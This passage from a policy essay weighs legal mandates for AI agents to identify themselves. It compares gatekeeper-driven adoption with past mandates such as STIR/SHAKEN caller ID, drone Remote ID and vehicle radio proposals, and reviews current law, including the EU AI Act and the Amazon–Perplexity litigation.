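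A company that earns money from identification and paid access tends to see unidentified, free access as a problem, even when it acts in good faith. It might also review a large customer's application faster than a student's. Amazon has a more direct conflict of interest, since it sells its own shopping services and can exclude rival agents from its store.

This could develop as it has in email. Berezin reports that Google and Microsoft receive mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that accept mail, while the share running their own mail servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in 2026. Convenience probably explains much of that change. But Berezin also describes how hard it is for a new independent server to get its mail accepted, and an agent from an unknown developer could face the same difficulty. Bush raised this concern about routing in 2011, asking whether operators would accept having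 their routes depend on an "administrative monopoly".

Defenders of gatekeepers argue, among other things, that lists of trusted agents can be open. Any website can check a Web Bot Auth signature without Cloudflare's help, and Cloudflare has proposed a common file format that would let anyone publish a list of agents' keys. This makes it easy to start a rival list, but most site owners will probably use whichever list their provider has selected. Openness limits a gatekeeper's power only if switching lists takes a click or two and some sites do it.

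Standards bodies offer a different safeguard. Anyone can join the IETF's working group on agent signatures, although employees of large companies write many of the documents because their employers pay for their time. The group also defines what counts as a valid signature, but leaves each website to decide whether to admit the agent that made it.

Allowing access to unsigned agents is the most direct way to protect newcomers. If an agent that isn't on any list can still read pages and place small orders, though slowly, a refusal by Cloudflare is an inconvenience rather than a ban. This weakens the incentive to sign, but a website could accept that except for large payments or thousands of requests. Gatekeepers should also publish their criteria, give reasons when they refuse an agent, and let its operator appeal to somebody outside the company. Otherwise, a developer can't tell whether its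 agent was refused because it failed a safety check or because it threatened somebody's business.

### When gatekeepers are enough

A gatekeeper that requires a protocol can overcome the problem of critical mass, because an agent that wants to enter has a reason to adopt it even if few others have. Suppose adopting a protocol costs a developer $160 a year and its agent earns $500 a year in one marketplace. If the marketplace requires the protocol and the agent has nowhere else to trade, the developer will adopt it. If the agent could earn $400 of that elsewhere, the developer would leave, because refusing would cost only $100. A gatekeeper like Gmail, which bulk senders can't easily replace, can therefore set such a condition alone, while small shops would have to set it together or rely on a shared provider.

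The gatekeeper must also be able to recognise non-adopters. A mail service can detect that a message lacks authentication, and a browser can detect that a page isn't encrypted. Unsigned agents are harder to recognise on ordinary web pages than on a channel built for agents or during payment.

Gatekeepers need to benefit from adoption themselves, so they will tend to neglect protocols that mostly help others. Google gains from reducing forged mail, and a marketplace gains from preventing fraud against its own customers. A shop gains much less from asking agents to announce their plans if the main benefit goes to other shops. It may even profit from conflict between agents, as when two purchasing agents bid up the price of the last chairs.

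An entry condition has to require the behaviour that provides the protection. A DMARC policy that tells receivers to do nothing satisfies Google's rule but doesn't stop forgery. An agent could likewise carry a valid ID and never read other agents' announcements. A marketplace that wants fewer conflicts would have to test whether agents respond to announcements, and suspend those that don't. It would also have to treat identified agents at least as well as silent ones, or developers will try to disguise their agents.

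A marketplace that admits only agents, has few close substitutes and covers its own fraud losses could probably meet all these conditions without a law. The open web meets them only in some places, mainly at checkouts and behind logins. Coding agents that share a repository fall in between, because the repository's owner can control every write to it but not what the same agents do in other people's repositories.

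## When a legal mandate is needed and how to design one

An agent can telephone a restaurant, write to a stranger or order from hundreds of small shops without going through any intermediary that checks how it identifies itself. A law could require agents to identify themselves in these cases. But it would also bind people who gain nothing from the protocol, and it could lock in a standard that engineers would otherwise soon replace.

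### Five questions to ask first

1. Is the benefit two-sided, so that early adopters gain little?
2. Does adoption cost more than its stand-alone benefit?
3. Do outsiders bear the harm when agents don't use the protocol?
4. Is there no gatekeeper with both the power and a reason to require it?
5. Can somebody check compliance?

If the answer to the first two questions is yes, adoption may never start, but a sponsor might still pay or insure the first adopters. The third question matters more in deciding whether a law is necessary, because a marketplace will pay to protect its own customers but hardly anyone will pay to protect strangers. That lack of funding can justify a mandate even for a one-sided protocol, such as the speed control that smooths traffic for the drivers behind.

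If a capable gatekeeper exists, it can usually act sooner than a legislature and correct its mistakes more easily. Lawmakers might then do better to regulate the gatekeeper, for example by giving rejected developers a right of appeal. If nobody can check compliance, a mandate burdens only honest developers.

### Caller ID and the old telephone network

Fraudsters often fake the number shown on the recipient's telephone. Congress passed the TRACED Act against such calls in December 2019. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large telephone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021 and gave smaller companies more time.

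As the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes, the caller's telephone company adds a signed token to the message that sets up the call. The token contains the company's name, the calling number and a grade of A, B or C for how much the company knows about its customer and the customer's right to use that number. The recipient's company fetches the public key to check the token. As with Web Bot Auth, the signature shows who vouches for the call but not whether the caller is honest. However, the system has a governing body that can withdraw a company's right to sign, which Web Bot Auth lacks.

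The answers to the five questions favoured a mandate here. The signature is useful only if another company checks it, a small company gains little by signing alone, and the victims are other companies' customers. A telephone company could refuse unsigned calls, but that would cut off many legitimate callers.

Years after the deadline, most calls still arrived without a signature. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication services, reported that 40.4% of calls arrived signed in June 2025, down from a peak of 49.3% in October 2024 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025*). By September the share was 38.0% (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*). The company mainly blames older equipment. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls as internet data, and a call loses its signature when it crosses any other kind of network.

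Suppose every call starts with a signature and crosses three networks. If 72% of networks can carry signatures, the chain formula gives 0.72³, so about 37% of calls arrive with theirs intact. If 90% of networks could carry them, about 73% of calls would arrive signed. The largest companies have mostly modernised. TNS (2026), which sells protection against robocalls, reports that 85% of the traffic between them was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller companies.

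Congress had anticipated the problem. The TRACED Act called for "reasonable measures" to authenticate calls on older networks by the same date in 2021. But the FCC interpreted this to let a company either upgrade its network or work on developing another solution, so a company could comply without authenticating any calls. In 2025 the FCC proposed a firmer rule. Companies would have two years to upgrade or to adopt one of the methods that now exist for older networks, according to Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*.

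A more precise order worked faster. In 2024 the FCC told companies to sign calls with their own certificates instead of borrowing another company's. ATIS (2026), the industry body that publishes the standards, counted more than 550 new companies in the system in 2025, up from just over 100 the year before. Most of the new companies joined between June and September 2025, but the share of calls that arrived with a signature fell over those months. Many of the newcomers' calls were probably already signed, so the order made it clearer who was responsible without extending coverage.

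### Drones that broadcast to few listeners

The FAA's Remote ID rule of January 2021 requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position, along with the position of the operator or the take-off point. An owner can buy a drone with this function built in or attach a separate module. Drones with neither may still fly in designated areas.

The FAA postponed enforcement. The original deadline for most operators was 16 September 2023, but those who couldn't comply in time were given until 16 March 2024 (Unmanned Airspace, *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*). DroneLife (2024) reports that the FAA wanted to give both manufacturers and operators more time.

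Remote ID has a reputation for uneven compliance, but no official compliance rate seems to exist, so the severity of the problem is hard to judge. Problems on the receiving side are better documented. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the rule in *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024). According to DroneLife, the tribal, state and local police forces the GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID, although they were among its intended users.

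If the police don't look for the broadcasts, drone owners have less reason to send them. Suppose a module costs $100 and the fine for flying without one is $1,000. An owner who cares only about money will buy the module if the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. The FAA can raise the fine by itself, but the chance of being caught depends on thousands of police officers who need receivers and training.

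### Cars that never got their radios

In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed that every new car carry a short-range radio to broadcast its position and speed to nearby cars. It estimated the cost at roughly $135 to $300 per car. The answers to the five questions favoured a mandate about as strongly as they could. A car would gain nothing from being the only one equipped, collisions would harm other road users, no gatekeeper could turn unequipped cars away, and inspectors could check each model before sale.

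The benefits would still have come slowly. If new cars replace 6% of the fleet each year, 30% of cars have the radio after five years, and only 9% of random pairs can exchange warnings. After ten years the figures are 60% and 36%.

The proposal depended on a radio technology called DSRC, for which the FCC had reserved frequencies in 1999. Other radios would have qualified only if they could communicate with DSRC radios. By 2017 a rival based on cellular technology was emerging, and carmakers disagreed about which to use. In November 2020 the FCC gave more than half of the frequencies to Wi-Fi and the rest to the cellular technology. NHTSA formally withdrew its proposal in November 2023.

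A protocol can therefore pass all five questions and still be a bad candidate for a mandate, because the questions don't cover whether the standard is ready or whether the resources it needs will remain available.

### Applying the questions to agents

| Question | Identification | Intent signalling | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided benefit? | Yes | Yes | For arbitration, but not for giving way |
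| Cost above stand-alone benefit? | Often, if sites block identified agents | Usually | Varies |
| Outsiders harmed? | Sometimes | Uncertain | Sometimes |
| No gatekeeper? | Mostly on open pages and in direct contact with people | Often | Seldom |
| Compliance checkable? | For commercial products | Only in part | Where the resource has a log |

The case for a legal mandate is strongest for requiring agents to identify themselves. When an agent defrauds somebody by telephone or email, the victim never chose to deal with it, and there is no shop involved that could require identification. A website often can't recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself, but regulators can test commercial products. They can install the product, send it to a page they control and see whether it signs its requests. That test would miss agents that individuals or criminals build for themselves. Where a payment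 network or a marketplace already requires identification to prevent its own losses, a law would add little.

A mandate on agents alone could also make honest identification a greater disadvantage, because it would require Perplexity and Meta to identify their agents while leaving every shop free to turn them away. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's view that outside shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. A small shop has a good claim to that freedom, but the claim is weaker for a very large shop that offers its own competing agent. A legislature that makes agents identify themselves should decide at the same time whether such a large shop may refuse them merely for being agents.

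Intent signalling isn't ready for a general mandate. Developers have no common vocabulary for intentions, and an inspector can see that an agent sent an announcement but not whether it matched the agent's plans. An announcement can also reveal a buyer's plans to a competitor. The least certain answer in the table is how much outsiders lose without intent signalling. Two purchasing agents that both try to buy the last chairs mainly inconvenience each other and the shop. Thousands of agents that switch on appliances at the same moment could affect everybody on the electricity grid, so a duty to announce large loads might make sense before a duty to announce purchases.

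Conflict resolution usually needs a legal mandate least, because the owner of a file or a stock of chairs can enforce priorities even on agents that follow no protocol. If the owner doesn't and outsiders are harmed, the law should apply to the owner rather than to every developer whose agent might use the resource. The argument is less clear for resources that nobody controls, such as the attention of an emergency service that many agents can call at once.

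### What the law requires now

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty would normally cover an agent that emails a sales clerk, but probably not one that only loads product pages and fills a basket, because that agent interacts with a website. Chan and colleagues observe that people who know they are dealing with an AI system may still not know which one.

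U.S. state laws also focus on preventing people from being deceived. Since 2019, California has prohibited using undisclosed bots to mislead people in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in consumer transactions when a customer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are human. None of these laws appears to require a shopping agent to identify itself to every website it visits.

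No general federal duty of that kind seems to exist either, but narrower rules cover some agents. The FCC decided in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices, so its existing rules apply to them. One of those rules requires such a call to begin by stating who is responsible for it. The BOTS Act of 2016 doesn't require a bot to identify itself, but it penalises one form of concealment, circumventing the controls that ticket sellers use to limit purchases.

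Amazon tried to get a similar result from the anti-hacking laws. The appeals court's ruling of August 2026 depended on how Perplexity's Comet works. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) treated the assistant as the user's tool, because the federal statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation and a tool is not a person. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

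The ruling does not give agents a right to stay anonymous. Smith limited it to the meaning of "access" in these statutes and to the facts before the court, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), which describes the injunction the appeals court later lifted.

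Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September 2026 it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin reports that Muse's users saw a message about Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The court does not seem to have ruled on the amended complaint yet.

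Technical standards for AI agents remain voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. That month one of its centres also proposed a project on how agents prove their identity and permissions. NIST is not a regulator, so developers will have to follow what it publishes only if a law or contract requires it. The initiative does not seem to have produced a finished identity standard yet.

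### Who should bear the duty, and where

Contract law puts the burden of identifying an agent on the customer, who accepted Amazon's terms but usually can't change how Comet presents itself to a website. In most cases, a mandate should instead put that duty on the operator, which runs the agent and holds its keys. Developers can build identification into an agent but can't control what happens after someone else modifies or hosts it, so they could have the smaller duty of shipping the product with identification switched on.

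*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity links an agent's action to a human or company that can answer for it. Thick identity separates one agent from another as a lasting actor with coherent goals, which is difficult when agents copy themselves and vanish. The paper argues for both and proposes a new kind of corporation, run by AI systems and owned by humans. The corporation's actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. An ordinary legal duty to identify agents can start with thin identity, which is enough for a defrauded shop to know whom to contact.

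Hosting complicates this because a host's signature can cover thousands of customers. The FCC has a workable rule for telephone calls, which lets another company do the technical work of signing but requires the responsible telephone company to choose the grade and use its own certificate. Businesses that run agents on somebody else's service could likewise sign with their own keys. A personal key would make private users easy to track, so the host should answer for them instead. People who run an agent on their own computer would count as their own operators, and a law could exempt them below some level of activity.

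A law on agents could apply to defined activities, much as aviation rules mostly apply to defined airspace. A duty covering every web request would be hard to enforce and would record a lot of harmless reading. Large payments, telephone calls to strangers and changes to someone else's account are reasonable places to start, in line with the limits that Chan and colleagues suggested for IDs.

### Standards, deadlines and audits

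Lawmakers can name a standard or describe an outcome, for instance that a shop must be able to verify an agent's operator. The car radio proposal shows the danger of naming a technology, and the duty on older telephone networks shows that a loosely described outcome may require almost nothing. The FCC combined the two approaches for modern networks. As a minimum, the first companies to comply had to meet three industry standards in the versions current on 31 March 2020, and ATIS has published newer versions since. A law on agents could set a measurable outcome, accept Web Bot Auth as one way to meet it, and require a regulator to review the list of accepted methods every two years.

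A software mandate doesn't need to allow the decade that aircraft owners had to install ADS-B Out. Telephone companies' rush to comply in 2025 suggests that many firms act only as a deadline approaches, so a short compliance period with a fixed end may work better than a long one with extensions. Six to twelve months seems reasonable once a standard is stable and free libraries exist, though that is a guess. Those libraries and a free testing service would probably help most small developers more than a cash subsidy.

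Exemptions should expire unless somebody renews them. The FCC re-examines its hardship extensions every year, and only two remained by December 2025 (FCC, 2025). Its May 2026 proposal would repeal extensions and tighten the conditions for each grade.

The new conditions address a weakness in what regulators can audit. A computer can confirm that a call has a valid signature, but only an investigation can show that the company knew its customer. The FCC also makes telephone companies police each other. They may accept calls only from companies listed in a public database, and listing requires a plan against illegal calls. A law could similarly make payment companies refuse large orders from agents whose operators aren't in a register. This would create the missing gatekeeper, but operators would need a way to appeal wrongful removal from the register. Auditors should also test whether the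 intended recipients receive the signals, since Remote ID required drones to broadcast without ensuring that the police were receiving the broadcasts.

### The case against acting early

The technical objection is serious because Web Bot Auth is still a draft, and a mandate based on this year's version could oblige developers to do the work twice. Suppose compliance costs the industry $10 million and a working standard prevents harm worth *H* a year. With probability *q*, the standard turns out to be useless and the industry has to pay again for a new one. If waiting a year would reveal whether the standard works, then on average acting now gains (1 − *q*)*H* and loses $10 million × *q* compared with waiting. At *q* = 0.5, acting now is better only if *H* is more than $10 million. At *q* = 0.2, the threshold falls to $2.5 million. A law that defines an outcome lowers *q*, because developers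 can change the method without waiting for new legislation.

A mandate can also favour large companies. If registration and audits cost $20,000 a year, a developer with ten million users pays a fifth of a cent per user, while one with 500 users pays $40. Exemptions for small operators reduce this difference, although criminals could then split their activity among many small operators. Even without a mandate, private lists of approved agents can disadvantage newcomers in the same way, and whoever runs them has less obligation to explain a refusal.

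Surveillance is harder to dismiss. Under Remote ID, anybody nearby can receive a drone's broadcast, which includes the position of the person flying it. A federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to Remote ID in 2022, partly because drones fly in public view, but reading about an illness through an agent is not a public act. A law on agents should copy Remote ID's practice of showing the public a number and letting only the authorities look up the owner. It should also forbid using identification data for advertising or individual pricing. Even so, officials will find other uses for a register created for fraud cases, so the surest protection is to collect less data by exempting ordinary browsing from the duty.

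Operators might also move abroad. For foreign calls, the FCC placed duties on the first American company to receive them. A law on agents could place similar duties on domestic payment companies and large shops. This would catch a foreign agent that makes a large purchase, but it would do little about one that poses as a person and only sends messages.

### The case against waiting

The car radios also show the harm that delay can do. The frequencies had been reserved for just over seventeen years when NHTSA proposed its rule, and less than four years later most of them were no longer reserved. The calculation above assumes that a legislature can make the same choice a year later on the same terms. There may be less time to act on agents than there was on cars, because companies are already building payment schemes and private identity lists that they will be reluctant to abandon.

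People who favor waiting can reply that software is much easier to change than a car, and that web encryption became normal and agent signing began without a law. Arbel and colleagues still expect voluntary adoption of their own proposal to be insufficient. Whether identification needs a mandate probably depends on the setting. Companies that want access to shops have a growing reason to sign, but an operator that profits from deceiving people by phone will never have one.

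Waiting for legislation also lets companies set the rules through their terms of service. Amazon's terms already require agents to identify themselves, bar them from private accounts and include a penalty. No legislature weighed the interests of users or competing developers before these terms took effect, and a court may enforce them long before Congress acts.

A legislature could reduce both risks by passing a narrow duty now and making it take effect only once a condition is met. For example, operators of agents that make large payments or call strangers might have to identify themselves twelve months after a regulator certifies that at least two independent implementations of a standard work together. Developers would know what was coming, and nobody would have to build on a draft. The regulator would also need a deadline for its decision, or companies that prefer anonymity could postpone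 the duty indefinitely by objecting to every draft.
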